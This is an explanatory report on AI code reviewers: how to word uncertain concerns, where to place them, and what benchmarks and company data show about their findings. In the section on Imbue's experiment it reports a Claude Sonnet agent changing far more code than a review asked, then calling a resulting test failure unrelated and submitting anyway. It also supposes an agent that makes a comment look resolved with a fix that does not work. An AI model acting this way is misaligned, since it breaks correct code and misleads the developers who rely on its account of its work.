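An AI reviewer can mislead developers by presenting a guess as a fact. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes how people rely too much on models that sound more certain than they should. The paper also cites a study in which people trusted a model more when it expressed medium uncertainty, so a modest tone can also lead developers to trust a comment more than they should.

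The opposite mistake is to hedge every comment the same way. Suppose a reviewer posts 20 comments and 12 are correct. If all 20 contain "this could potentially", a hedged comment has a 60% chance of being correct, which is what developers would have assumed without the hedge. If the reviewer hedges only its eight weakest comments and two of those are correct, hedged comments are right 25% of the time and plain ones 83%. Developers can then use the hedge to decide where to look first.

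Permanent disclaimers have the same weakness as uniform hedges. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people solved reasoning and estimation problems with AI advice. In at least some cases, people relied less on wrong advice when it carried a permanent disclaimer, had its uncertain words highlighted, or only implied the answer. But these measures generally didn't help people rely on the AI at the right times, and some people became more confident after a poor decision.

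*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows that where an AI places its hedges can strongly affect whether people accept its choices. In a set of recorded exchanges, a person who could see a target pattern but not the AI's board told the AI which puzzle pieces to place. The AI often replied by repeating the person's vague description, even when it had picked the wrong piece. The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people and asked what they would do next. Only 36% of the AI's choices were correct. The table shows how often people accepted the AI's choices with each of four versions of its message.

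| Message | Correct choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and hedges on wrong choices | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and hedges when the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right choices from wrong ones. A precise description let them compare the AI's piece with the one they had meant, and they caught many more mistakes without rejecting more correct choices. The hedges in the third row helped further, but only because the researchers knew the right answers and put hedges on about half of the wrong choices, which no deployed system can do.

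The last row is closer to what an AI reviewer could do, because the model hedged based on its own uncertainty. Of the 42 choices it hedged, 13 were correct. People became much more suspicious of those 13 and accepted slightly more of the unhedged mistakes. They were no better at telling correct choices from mistakes than people who saw only the description. So a reviewer should probably put more effort into describing what it found than into hedging, at least until its makers have checked that it hedges the comments that are more likely to be wrong.

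### What a usable suspicion contains

A developer can act on a suspicion if the comment includes five things:

- the failure that the reviewer fears
- what it observed in the code
- what it couldn't establish
- the cheapest check that would settle the matter
- the harm if the defect is real

Including observations has the best experimental support, because precise descriptions helped people so much in the puzzle experiment. A code author reading a review is in a similar position, since they know what the code was meant to do and can notice when the reviewer has misunderstood it. However, the participants were judging something the AI had done, while a code author is judging a claim about their own work. Google's experience with misread warnings, described earlier, supports naming the failure plainly.

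Studies of how AI expresses doubt have mostly tested general phrases such as "I'm not sure", so the case for naming the missing fact rests on reasoning. In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants had to guess why the AI was unsure. When it hedged in the first person, 21% attributed its doubt to its own limitations, compared with 7% when the hedge was impersonal. A code author who blames the reviewer's limitations may ignore the comment. A comment such as "I couldn't see the payment service's code" leaves less to guess and shows the author where to look.

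The evidence for including a check is indirect. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, people made far fewer wrong decisions when they could check an alert, and the later studies suggest that how much time or effort checking takes also matters. Neither result shows that developers are more likely to check a concern when the comment tells them how. The case for describing the harm also rests on reasoning. In the earlier calculation, a 30% chance was worth reporting for a 300-minute defect but not for a small one, and the code's author can't make that judgement without knowing how much harm the defect could do. None of these experiments involved code review or tested the five parts together.

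### The double charge, written four ways

The simplest version of the payment comment is a bare alarm:

> This charges customers twice.

The author learns immediately from the comment what the danger is and that it matters. But at 30% confidence, the comment would usually be wrong, and an author who believes it may rewrite correct code.

A vague hedge avoids the false claim:

> This retry could potentially cause issues with payments.

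But it doesn't name the failure or give the author anything to check, and it makes a serious concern sound like a routine caution.

A reviewer could give a number instead:

> Possible double charge. Confidence: 30%.

This is better because it names the failure and states the uncertainty. Most authors would know without being told that charging a customer twice is serious. But they can't judge whether the 30% is well calibrated, and the comment leaves out that whether the double charge can happen depends on the payment service. A busy author might read it as a 70% chance that there is nothing to do.

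The full form takes longer to read:

> **This retry may charge the customer twice, which would be serious, but I haven't confirmed it.** It could happen if the payment service takes the money but its response gets lost. `charge` sends no payment identifier, and I found no setting that turns on duplicate detection. I couldn't check whether the service discards repeated requests, because its code is in another repository, but you should be able to find out from its documentation or the payments team. If it doesn't discard them, customers will lose money and we'll have to refund them.

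The author can check each claim about the shop's code and knows which question remains. Someone who already knows the answer can resolve the concern in one reply. The comment leaves out the 30% because that number came from a guess about how many payment services discard duplicates. A team that had calibrated its reviewer's scores could reasonably include a percentage. The heading states severity and confidence separately, with two levels of confidence instead of a finer scale.

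By the earlier figures, the comment is worth 66 minutes if the author checks it. That rises to 72 minutes if clear instructions cut the check from ten minutes to four, but falls to about 33 if vague wording leads half of authors to dismiss the concern without checking. The main benefit of the full form would therefore be getting more authors to check the concern, and that effect would need testing.

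The full form is too long for most comments. A misspelt log message needs only "nit: 'recieved' should be 'received'". A comment on a confirmed bug can give a failing test in place of the missing fact and suggested check. Even a comment on a suspicion should start with the possible failure, since some authors will read only the first line.

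## Where each concern should appear, and who should receive it

Developers judge a concern partly by where they find it. They have to deal with an error that stops a program from compiling, but they can leave a review comment for later, and they may never open an optional list. The makers of an AI reviewer can therefore use a concern's placement, as well as its label, to show how much attention it needs. They can also choose who receives it, which matters when one person could resolve the concern in a minute and another would need an hour.

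### Google's three tiers

Google tolerates more mistakes from its analysers in some places than in others. Sadowski and colleagues describe three main ones:

| Where results appear | Who sees them | Effective false positives allowed | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler errors | Anyone who builds the code | None | Correctness problems, with a simple fix where possible |
| Comments in code review | The author and reviewers | Under 10% | Problems that need some thought, and matters of style |
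| Optional layer in the code browser | Teams that switch it on | No stated limit | Results that specialists have to vet |

Google's C++ team found that developers ignored compiler warnings, which let the build continue, so it made its new checks produce errors instead. Before enabling a new error, engineers fix every existing case in Google's code. Developers then see the error only when they make a new mistake.

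The choice of tier depends on more than certainty. A severe problem may go into code review if fixing the existing cases would require restructuring a lot of code. Style remarks also go there. A developer who has disabled a block of code for a quick experiment doesn't want a compiler error about unreachable code, but may welcome the remark when preparing the code for others to read.

The code browser hides results until a team asks for them. Some security and privacy analyses appear there because specialists have to examine the results to determine whether there is a problem. These results go to a team that wants them, whereas the FindBugs dashboard relied on ordinary engineers choosing to visit it.

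A finding that blocks the merge is the closest thing an AI reviewer has to a compiler error. Anthropic's service never blocks a merge by itself, but a team can write a script that does so if there are any Important findings. Few AI findings would meet Google's standard for this. A crash that the reviewer has reproduced might, but an Important label isn't enough, because it doesn't show how certain the finding is.

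### What changed when Facebook moved its reports

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), written by engineers at the company, describes two ways of delivering reports from Infer, a tool that analyses code for crashes and similar errors. At first, Infer ran every night on the whole Android codebase. Its makers reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers they thought best able to fix them. Developers fixed almost none of these issues, although the makers believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false. The makers then had Infer comment on changes during code review. Developers fixed more than 70% of the issues it reported this way, even though the analysis and the rate of false positives were the same.

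Facebook's developers gave two explanations. A report on old code made them stop their current work and recall that code, while a review comment reached them when they were already thinking about the code it concerned. Nightly reports were also hard to assign, because the person who had caused the problem might have moved to other work or left the company.

The comparison with the nightly list isn't entirely fair, because Infer normally reports only issues that the change introduces during code review, so the two sets of bugs were different. Developers in Google's survey were far less likely to consider problems in merged code real, which suggests that many bugs on the nightly list had already proved harmless. Some of the difference may therefore come from the age of the code rather than from when the reports were delivered. Both explanations still favour raising a doubt while the author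 is working on the change.

An AI reviewer has limited time to check a concern before reporting it. Infer's developers aimed to comment within 15 to 20 minutes and warned that a comment after an hour could come too late. Anthropic's reviews take 20 minutes on average, so if verification took much longer, the loss of programmers' attention might outweigh the gain in precision.

Facebook also had an analyser for security and privacy flaws, Zoncolan, which sent alarms to different readers:

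- If a category of alarm was very reliable, Zoncolan commented directly on the change and explained how an attacker could exploit the flaw.
- If an alarm needed an expert, it went to the security engineer on duty, who could block the change and help the author.
- Any other alarm went onto a master list, which security engineers searched when they reviewed a project.

Zoncolan, Facebook's analyser, ran only about a third of its categories on new changes. In six months, it prevented 211 severe issues at review time and detected 122 in merged code. Some of those 122 may have been in code older than the analyser, so the figure doesn't show how many weak alarms proved right. Facebook could keep weak alarms off authors' screens without deleting them because it had people whose job included reading them. A small company without a security team would have nobody to read the master list.

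### Caps, repeat reviews and silence

Anthropic's service comments on individual lines and also lists all its findings on a separate page, in a table sorted by severity. An author can use the table to see how much work there is to do.

To reduce the number of comments, Anthropic suggests giving only a count of the nits beyond the fifth. The author loses little that way, but a count would be useless for suspicions, because an author who read "plus one uncertain concern" couldn't tell whether it was about a slow page or a double charge. A team that caps nits should make sure its reviewer doesn't label suspicions as nits.

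Grouping related concerns into one comment loses less information. In May, GitHub (2026) changed its Copilot reviewer to make a repeated point only once, such as a suggestion to rename a variable throughout a pull request. The same method would suit uncertain concerns that depend on the same assumption. If five functions retry a payment without an identifier, one comment can list all five, and the payments team can settle them with one answer.

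A reviewer that runs after every revision can keep raising new issues. Anthropic suggests reporting only Important findings after the first review, so that style comments don't push a one-line fix into a seventh round. But a language model may miss a serious problem on its first run and find it on its second, so the rule should allow suspected severe problems as well as confirmed bugs.

Teams can also set different standards for different folders. Under Anthropic's stricter rule for less critical folders, the reviewer reports only near-certain findings. This makes sense for small internal tools, but if the shop kept its nightly billing job in such a folder, the reviewer would not report a 30% chance of double charges.

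Folder rules can also help a reviewer find more problems. Codex follows the `AGENTS.md` file closest to the changed code. OpenAI tested such rules on changes that broke them and on similar changes that didn't. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) reports that the reviewer made 98% of the required findings with the rules and 58.3% without them. It gives no comparable figure for false alarms, but warns that broad instructions easily created noise and recommends narrow rules that include a safe alternative.

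The shop could write a rule for its payments folder that every retry of a payment must reuse the same identifier. The new line would then break that rule, regardless of how the payment service handles duplicates. The reviewer could report the violation with near certainty, although it would still be unclear whether customers would be charged twice.

On GitHub, OpenAI's hosted reviewer posts only concerns at its two highest priority levels, so lower-rated concerns don't appear in the review.

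If an AI reviewer posts nothing, developers can't tell whether it found nothing, dropped an uncertain concern, or crashed before it finished. Anthropic's service marks a clean review as having found no issues and sometimes adds a short comment. But a positive message can give too much assurance. In *Stop false review statements*, Linux kernel maintainer Krzysztof Kozlowski (2026) objected angrily when an AI reviewer issued the kind of formal statement that human reviewers use to vouch for a patch. He also complained of the tool's false positives and misleading comments. A more modest message would be "No confirmed bugs found", followed by any important question that the reviewer couldn't settle.

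### What hidden findings are worth

CodeRabbit tests new models on about 100 known bugs from open-source pull requests. It distinguishes two streams of comments. The *actionable stream* contains only confident comments that call for a change, while the *full stream* also includes nits, low-confidence comments and comments on code outside the diff. CodeRabbit is a vendor testing its own product, but the tests give some idea of what developers miss if they read only the confident comments.

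In CodeRabbit's July test, *Claude Opus 5 review* (2026), Opus 5 at a very high effort setting was more precise than CodeRabbit's usual mix of models in the actionable stream (39.3% vs. 35.2%) but less precise in the full stream (28.6% vs. 32.8%). It also produced about four times as many nits, and its actionable comments caught fewer of the known bugs (55.2% vs. 61.1%). Of the three Opus 5 configurations, the one at default effort caught the most bugs when every comment was counted, but only 26.4% of its comments were correct.

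When CodeRabbit tested Claude Opus 4.8, and again when it tested Claude Fable 5 in June, it counted the bugs caught in both streams:

| Reviewer | Caught by actionable comments | Caught by any comment |
|---|---|---|
| Usual mix, in the Opus 4.8 test | 62% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 72% |
| Usual mix, in the Fable 5 test | 63% | 69% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62% | 70% |

A developer who saw only the actionable stream would therefore have missed 6% to 11% of the known bugs, even though the reviewer had found them.

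Finding the extra bugs in the full stream would have taken a lot of reading. For Fable 5, CodeRabbit reports 65 bugs caught at 32.8% precision in the actionable stream, and 74 caught at 19.4% in the full stream. If each bug caught corresponds to one correct comment, the actionable stream had about 200 comments and the full stream about 380. The roughly 180 additional, weaker comments caught nine more bugs, about one for every 20 comments. At that rate, and with the times used earlier (10 minutes to check each comment, plus 20 if it is a false alarm), posting them all would save time only if each extra bug caught saved almost ten hours. The estimate is rough, partly because the test doesn't count comments about other real bugs as correct.

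Most weak findings shouldn't be shown directly to the author, but a few severe ones should. A collapsed list is a poor place for those severe findings. The payment comment is worth 66 minutes if the author checks it, but less than 7 if only one author in ten opens the list. A list is still better than deletion, because the team can later check how many of the hidden findings were real. The usual measures of success may not reveal the loss. DoorDash, a delivery company with its own AI reviewer, warns that a high acceptance rate can make a reviewer look useful while it misses important issues.

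### The author, the maintainers or everyone

Linux kernel developers email their changes to mailing lists, and maintainers decide what to accept into their part of the kernel. In March 2026, Roman Gushchin of Google announced *Sashiko*, an AI system that reviews these changes, in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. He reported that it found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed. The plan was to let the maintainers of each part choose whether Sashiko's emails went to the change's author, the maintainers, volunteers or everyone.

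Kernel developers disagree about how much noise Sashiko makes. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) reports that Andrew Morton, who maintains the memory-management code, wanted to make Sashiko a mandatory part of the process, citing a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes, another maintainer, replied that this was the rate per review, not per comment. If ten reviews had three comments each, and six of those reviews had one comment that identified a real bug, the hit rate would be 60% per review but only 20% per comment.

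In *Sashiko to track linux-mtd*, Walle (2026) at first wanted Sashiko's emails about the kernel's flash memory code to go only to the maintainers, who would pass on the useful parts. Otherwise, people submitting changes might respond to wrong suggestions. After about five weeks, Raynal (2026) reported that most findings were correct, though not always worth another version of the change. Copying them out by hand took too long, so Raynal proposed that Sashiko reply to everyone, including the author of the change. Both Walle and Kuwano (2026) agreed.

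The developers of ext4, a widely used file system, also widened the audience in steps. Tso (2026) explained on the kernel mailing list that they first sent reviews only to the authors and the maintainer, then added the ext4 mailing list once people were satisfied that false positives were rare enough. Starting with a small audience limits the damage early false positives can do, damage that Coverity's engineers had found hard to repair.

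If only the author receives a comment, they may act on bad advice before anyone can object. Danilo Krummrich, another kernel developer, therefore wanted Sashiko to ask authors to raise its comments on the mailing list before changing their code. Gushchin (2026) replied that it would be simpler to copy in a mailing list or a maintainer as "a second pair of eyes". A wider audience also helps when a concern is uncertain, because another reader may know the missing fact.

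An AI reviewer should usually report existing bugs to the maintainer of the affected code, because someone submitting a small change may know nothing about that code. Raynal complained that Sashiko presented existing bugs as prominently as new ones. According to LWN, most Sashiko reviews keep to the code being changed, but those that comment on other code often do so several times.

### When a coding agent receives the comment

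In an LWN discussion of Sashiko, iabervon (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, argued that false alarms can make code worse as well as waste time, because developers may act on them. A reviewer that caught half of all bugs would still make the code worse if developers introduced twice as many while responding to its other comments. iabervon was worried about "overly convincing false positives" as well as noise.

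Paf (2026), who uses Sashiko, thought the worry was overblown. In Paf's experience, Sashiko's firm bug reports had never been wrong. Its tentative comments were less reliable, but often concerned code that was hard to read. In *Neat*, another developer, calvinowens (2026), wrote that Sashiko had correctly identified a bug but suggested confusing solutions, and that rejecting its false alarms had often been instructive. These are individual impressions, and nobody in the discussion had counted the bugs that developers introduced in response to comments.

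The danger is probably greater when an AI agent receives the comments, because it may treat each one as an instruction. This practice is already normal. A developer can ask Codex to fix a finding by replying `@codex fix the P1 issue`. Anthropic describes teams that have Claude work through all unresolved comments on its own pull requests until only human approval is missing. Since August, Copilot has also been able to automatically review pull requests written by bots, according to GitHub (2026). An uncertain comment can therefore lead to a code change before any person has considered it.

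Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) tested a chain of three agents, one to write a change, one to review it and one to respond to the review. Across all the tasks, review had no statistically significant effect on the average test score. To look for harm, the researchers took 15 changes that already passed every test. The reviewer commented on eight of them. Six comments asked for more tests, and two raised real problems or possible edge cases. After the third agent responded, one change no longer passed.

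In one case, Claude Opus had correctly fixed a bug in how a web browser read colours, and the reviewer asked for tests. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, added them but also rewrote how the code rounded numbers. When an existing test then failed, Sonnet concluded that the failure was unrelated and submitted the change. The reviewer's request was reasonable, but Sonnet caused damage by changing more than the comment asked for, which Imbue calls overreach.

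Longer comments led to more overreach. In 64 trials, Imbue gave the agents either a short summary of the review or the full version with its detailed reasoning:

| Agent responding to the review | Average lines changed, summary | Average lines changed, full review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 9 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet | 19 | 46 |

One change passed 16 of 17 tests before review. Sonnet edited four lines when given the summary, and the score stayed the same, but when given the full review it edited 113 lines in eight files, and only eight tests passed. Sonnet's severe failures disappeared when the instructions allowed it to skip anything it wasn't confident about. Neither the length of the review nor the wording of the instructions affected Opus much, so the problem may fade as the models teams use for this work improve.

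Imbue's experiment was small, and most of the comments in it were legitimate, so it doesn't measure what agents do with false alarms. But an agent that breaks correct code after a sensible request could presumably also break it after a mistaken one. The result also limits the earlier advice about wording, because the observations a person needs to judge a suspicion may lead a weaker agent to redesign code unnecessarily. A team could have an agent investigate an uncertain comment without letting it edit the code.

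### Who should hear about the double charge

The concern about the payment retry should appear as a comment on the new line, and no cap on nits or rule about repeat reviews should remove it. It shouldn't block the merge automatically, because it is more likely to be wrong than right. It also shouldn't go into an optional list, because few authors would open the list and customers could lose money as soon as the change went live.

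The author should receive the comment, because the author will have to change the code if the defect is real. The AI reviewer should also notify someone on the payments team, who can probably explain in a minute how the service treats a repeated request. That interrupts someone not otherwise involved in the change, so it makes sense only for severe concerns. If the AI reviewer did it for every question it couldn't settle, the payments team would soon stop answering. The human reviewer should also see the comment and wait for an answer before approving the change. The answer could be a link to the payment service's documentation.

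If an agent wrote the change, the question should go to the developer who submitted it. An agent told to fix the problem might attach a new identifier to each payment attempt. The comment would then appear resolved, but the payment service would still treat the attempts as separate payments. The agent could instead search for the service's documentation and report what it found. Once a person had confirmed that the service doesn't discard duplicates by other means, the agent could fix the problem correctly by creating one identifier before the first attempt and reusing it for every retry.

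## What AI reviewers find and what developers do with it

Careful wording and placement help only if an AI reviewer finds real defects and developers respond to its comments. Researchers can now measure fairly well how many known bugs a reviewer finds. Developers' responses are harder to measure because companies count different things under similar names.

### A benchmark of confirmed bugs

Some companies want AI to both write and review code with almost no human supervision. Yang, He and colleagues built CRBugBench to test whether AI reviewers are good enough for that (*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, 2026). It contains 1,800 changes that each introduced a bug, 1,000 from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large private codebases at one company.

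In half of the open-source tasks, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug and the author had fixed it before the merge. In the other half, human reviewers had missed the bug. The researchers traced those missed bugs back from later fixes, much as the Mozilla study did, and had a language model remove doubtful cases. When they checked 40 of the final bugs by hand, 37 were genuine and detectable from the available context.

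The AI reviewer gets the change, its description and the repository as it stood at the time. Nothing in the prompt mentions a bug. The reviewer lists its findings in order of severity, and three language models vote on whether any of them describes the known bug. The main score is the share of bugs that appear among the first five findings. These are some of the results on the open-source tasks:

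| Model | Bugs people caught before merge | Bugs people found after merge | Average | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 6.3 |

The best score rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Companies have released newer models since, so current reviewers probably find more.

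However, much of the rise comes from longer lists. Opus 4.6 wrote only two or three findings per review, so it rarely used all five places. If only the first finding counts, the average rose much less, from 36% to 42%. A developer who reads only the first comment would have noticed little of the improvement.

Every model did worse on the bugs that people found after the merge, as expected, since human reviewers and any tests had already missed them. These scores are more useful for a team that keeps its human reviewers, because they show what an AI reviewer would add.

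### Where the reviewers go wrong

Scores fell by up to 25.5% on the private codebases, which average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 in the open-source projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks, and Yang and colleagues estimate that this difference explains a fifth of the gap in scores. Models may also have seen the open-source projects in training, perhaps including the later fixes, but they couldn't have seen the private code.

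The reviewers seldom failed because they hadn't opened the right file. The six strongest models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs. They posted a finding about that file in 80.2% of runs, but described the bug correctly in only 56.2%. In about 15% of runs, the reviewer read the right file and posted nothing about it. The study didn't classify these failures by whether the reviewer had suspected a problem and dropped it.

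The reviewers also accepted a lot without checking it. They ran code in only 8% of their steps and spent most of the rest reading and searching. In one change to Selenium, a browser automation tool, a condition in the code didn't match the intended behavior given in both a code comment and the pull request's description, but every model accepted it as correct.

The reviewers found severe bugs more easily than minor ones. Large changes, changes that mixed several kinds of files, and bug fixes were harder to review. Bug fixes may be harder because the reviewer concentrates on whether the fix works and pays less attention to what else it breaks. The payment retry is a bug fix, and a reviewer could easily confirm that it works and miss the double charge.

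### What prompts and extra agents add

The standard prompt in these tests asked for only important findings. Yang and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for a more comprehensive list, ranked by severity. With Opus 4.8, this raised the average score by 5.8 percentage points and the cost by about 10%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose by 5.3 points. Opus 5's score did not improve, although its lists grew from about six findings to ten. So the earlier advice to search broadly and filter later held for the models that wrote short lists, but it would only have given a team using Opus 5 more findings to filter.

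Five arrangements that used several agents with GPT-5.6 Sol gained an average of 2.8 points at 3.7 times the cost. The best arrangement, which merged five independent reviews, gained 4.7 points at more than five times the cost. When one agent instead had helpers investigate different questions, the reviewer found more of the bugs that human reviewers had missed but fewer of those that people had caught.

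Developers rate this method more highly. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 55% of respondents had used several passes or several agents or seen others do so, and they ranked it among the more helpful ways to improve AI reviews. Extra passes may have benefits that CRBugBench doesn't measure, such as removing wrong comments, or developers may overestimate how much the passes help.

Letting the model work longer had the largest effect. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, went from about 36% at its lowest effort setting to 57% at its highest, but the cost rose 23-fold.

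### What recall leaves out

CRBugBench measures recall but provides little information about false alarms. Each task has one known bug, and the judges check only whether a finding matches it. The other findings could be real bugs that nobody recorded, nits, or problems the AI reviewer made up.

The published figures give a rough idea of how many other findings a developer would have to read. About one in five of Opus 4.6's findings matched the known bug, compared with one in eight of Opus 5's. Opus 5 found many more bugs, but it also produced about 5.5 other findings per review, against 1.8 for Opus 4.6. Nobody checked how many of those other findings were correct. The limit of five findings stops a reviewer from scoring well by commenting on every line, but four of the five can be wrong without lowering the score. The benchmark also has no changes that are known to be sound, so it doesn't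 measure how often a reviewer reports a bug where there is none.

Benchmarks built on human review comments err in the opposite direction and make correct findings look wrong. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin et al., 2024) describes this problem at Google, where a team tested its own AI reviewer on old code. Human reviewers may point out a problem once and expect the author to fix it throughout, so the tool's comments on other instances look like false alarms.

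Scores on such benchmarks can be very low. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested three AI reviewers on changes to the files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. The reviewers raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the 1,962 concerns that people had raised. These files are prose, and people often asked whether a rule was necessary or out of date, so the result may not apply to code. It shows that the AI reviewers noticed different things from people, but not how many of the AI reviewers' comments were right.

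### What companies report from daily use

Companies mostly report what developers do with an AI reviewer's comments. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures for the reviewers they sell. Google has published a figure for AutoCommenter, which comments on breaches of the company's coding guidelines (Vijayvergiya et al.). Beko, a home appliance maker, let researchers study a reviewer based on GPT-4, and *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian et al., 2024) reports the results.

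| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues (OpenAI) | 52.7% | Comments that the author addressed with a code change |
| The same, changes written by Codex | 46% | Comments that led the author to change the code |
| The same, changes written by people | 53% | Comments that led the author to change the code |
| Anthropic | Under 1% | Findings that its engineers marked as incorrect |
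| Vijayvergiya and colleagues (Google) | About 40% | Comments whose problem the author fixed before the merge, estimated from a sample |
| Cihan and colleagues (Beko) | 73.8% | Comments that authors labelled "Resolved" when they had to choose a label |

The three companies measure success differently, so these numbers don't show which reviewer is best. Suppose each tool posted a question about whether the payment retry could charge a customer twice, and the author confirmed that the payment service discards duplicates. At OpenAI the comment would lower the acted-on rate, because no code changed. At Anthropic it would probably count as a success, because the question was reasonable and nobody would mark it as incorrect. At Beko the author would label it "Won't fix" or "Closed", and it would count against the tool.

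The comments also differ. A missing full stop or a badly named function takes seconds to fix, so a tool that comments on such things can have a high acted-on rate without preventing any harm. Even at Beko, where all the projects used the same tool, the share of "Resolved" comments ranged from 55% in one project to 90% in another.

Google's figure is the only one in the table for which researchers compared the comments with the code that followed. They ran the tool on 6,000 pairs of file versions, each consisting of the version that had received a comment and the version that the author later merged. In half of the pairs, the comment no longer appeared in the merged version. The researchers read 40 of those cases and found that the author had fixed the problem in 80% of them, which gives 50% × 80% = 40%. Because they checked only 40 cases, the true share could plausibly be from 33% to 45%.

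Beko's figure depends on developers labeling comments honestly. They had to label every comment on their changes before they could merge, and Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some may have chosen "Resolved" for comments they hadn't acted on. The researchers counted only 88 commits (saved sets of changes) between the tool's comments and the first human comment, and 69 after a human comment. One commit can address many comments, so these counts don't prove that the labels were wrong, but they are a reason to treat the figure with caution.

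The difference between 46% and 53% at OpenAI is also hard to interpret. The reviewer may be wrong more often about code that a model wrote. People may also care less about such code, or understand it too poorly to judge a comment on it. Trębacz and colleagues think the two rates are similar enough to suggest that the reviewer still works on code from the same underlying model, although they note that the two sets of changes aren't strictly comparable.

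When an agent makes the repair, a code change doesn't show that a person agreed with the comment. Developers at OpenAI often used Codex to address comments. The Japanese system that turns old review comments into rules has a mode in which it repairs the code itself and records the result as fixed. One repair can also count toward several comments. Asada and colleagues found 190 comments based on that system's rules that had a recorded code change, but 58 of them were on the same line as another reviewer's comment that also had a recorded change. They warn against comparing their rates with those of pull request reviewers.

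The acted-on rate is still useful to a team that tracks one reviewer over time. If it falls from 50% to 30% after a model update, something has probably gone wrong. But a team shouldn't try to maximize it, because the easiest way to raise it is to have the reviewer stop asking about defects that are unlikely to be real but would be serious if they were.

### Why few complaints don't prove high precision

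Anthropic's figure of just under 1% includes only the wrong findings that engineers marked. If they mark one wrong finding in ten, almost 10% of findings are wrong. If they mark one in thirty, almost 30% could be.

Developers at Google clicked a feedback button on only about 10% of AutoCommenter's comments in code review and 2% of those in the code editor. During the tool's first months, when about 3,000 volunteers were using it, 46% of the comments with feedback had received a negative click. If developers gave feedback on 10% of comments at that time too, they complained about fewer than 5% of all comments. But 15 other developers rated about 370 of the comments with feedback and judged 40% of them not useful. Comments that attract clicks may be unusual, but a complaint rate below 5% would clearly have been a poor guide to the quality of the comments.

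The raters' judgements helped Google improve the tool. Some comments cited guidelines that covered so many topics that authors couldn't tell what they had done wrong. Others were correct but not worth returning to the editor to fix. Google stopped the tool from citing 17 of the guidelines behind these comments, and the share of positive feedback on past comments rose from 54% to 66%. After the team removed five more guidelines and rewrote the summaries that developers saw, it reached its target of 80%.

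OpenAI reports that more than 80% of reactions to its reviewer's comments are positive, a figure with the same weakness.

Developers also can't give feedback on correct findings that a tool withholds. AutoCommenter at first posted only comments with a confidence score of at least 0.98. When the team read several hundred of the withheld comments, about 80% were correct.

### When a code change doesn't settle the concern

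A developer may change the code in response to a comment without fixing the defect. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, argues against calling a concern resolved without evidence about a particular version of the code, and for checking again when later changes affect that evidence.

Alenezi gives the example of a function that reads a quantity and should reject zero and negative numbers. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3. The author then makes four changes:

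1. Reformatting alters the line but not what it does, and the review tool marks the comment as outdated.
2. A new check rejects −3 but still accepts zero.
3. The author moves the check into a helper function and gets it right.
4. A later edit to the helper lets zero through again.

A tool that tracks only the commented line would mark the concern resolved after the reformatting, and one that reruns the reviewer's example would pass the incomplete repair. Neither tool would detect the defect when it came back.

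Alenezi compared three ways to decide whether a concern had been resolved, using 441 constructed concerns about small Python programs, each with a history of later changes. When the defect was still present, treating the concern as resolved once someone changed the line the reviewer had commented on was wrong 73% of the time, and rerunning only the reviewer's example was wrong 37% of the time. Rerunning three tests whenever the code they depended on changed reduced the error to 11% and detected 80% of the defects that returned.

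The exact percentages mean little outside the experiment, because Alenezi chose how many of the histories would contain reformatting, partial repairs and relapses. Nobody has measured how common these are in real pull requests. But Google's own check supports the same conclusion, since a fifth of the comments that disappeared in its sample did so without the author fixing the problem.

The faulty fix for the double charge described earlier, in which every attempt gets a new identifier, would also fall into this gap. A test that requires both attempts to use the same identifier would catch it. If the team keeps the test, it would also catch a later edit to `charge` that brings the problem back.

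### How AI comments change human review

An AI reviewer also affects what people look for themselves. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers in 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 problems in the programs, from duplicated code to logic errors. Developers started a third of the reviews from scratch, a third from a review by GPT-4, and a third from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers presented as the work of an AI.

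Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported an average of 11.8 problems, compared with 7.7 for those who started from scratch. But both groups found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Two experienced developers rated all the problems, and they judged the planted ones the most serious and GPT-4's additional ones the least serious, so the AI's help had mostly added minor remarks.

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so developers who started from them added very few. They tended to stay with the lines that the AI had flagged. Reviews written from scratch covered 484 different lines, while those that began with GPT-4's comments covered 371. Starting from an AI review didn't make developers more confident. It didn't save time either, even when the review listed every planted problem, because developers still had to check each comment against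 the code.

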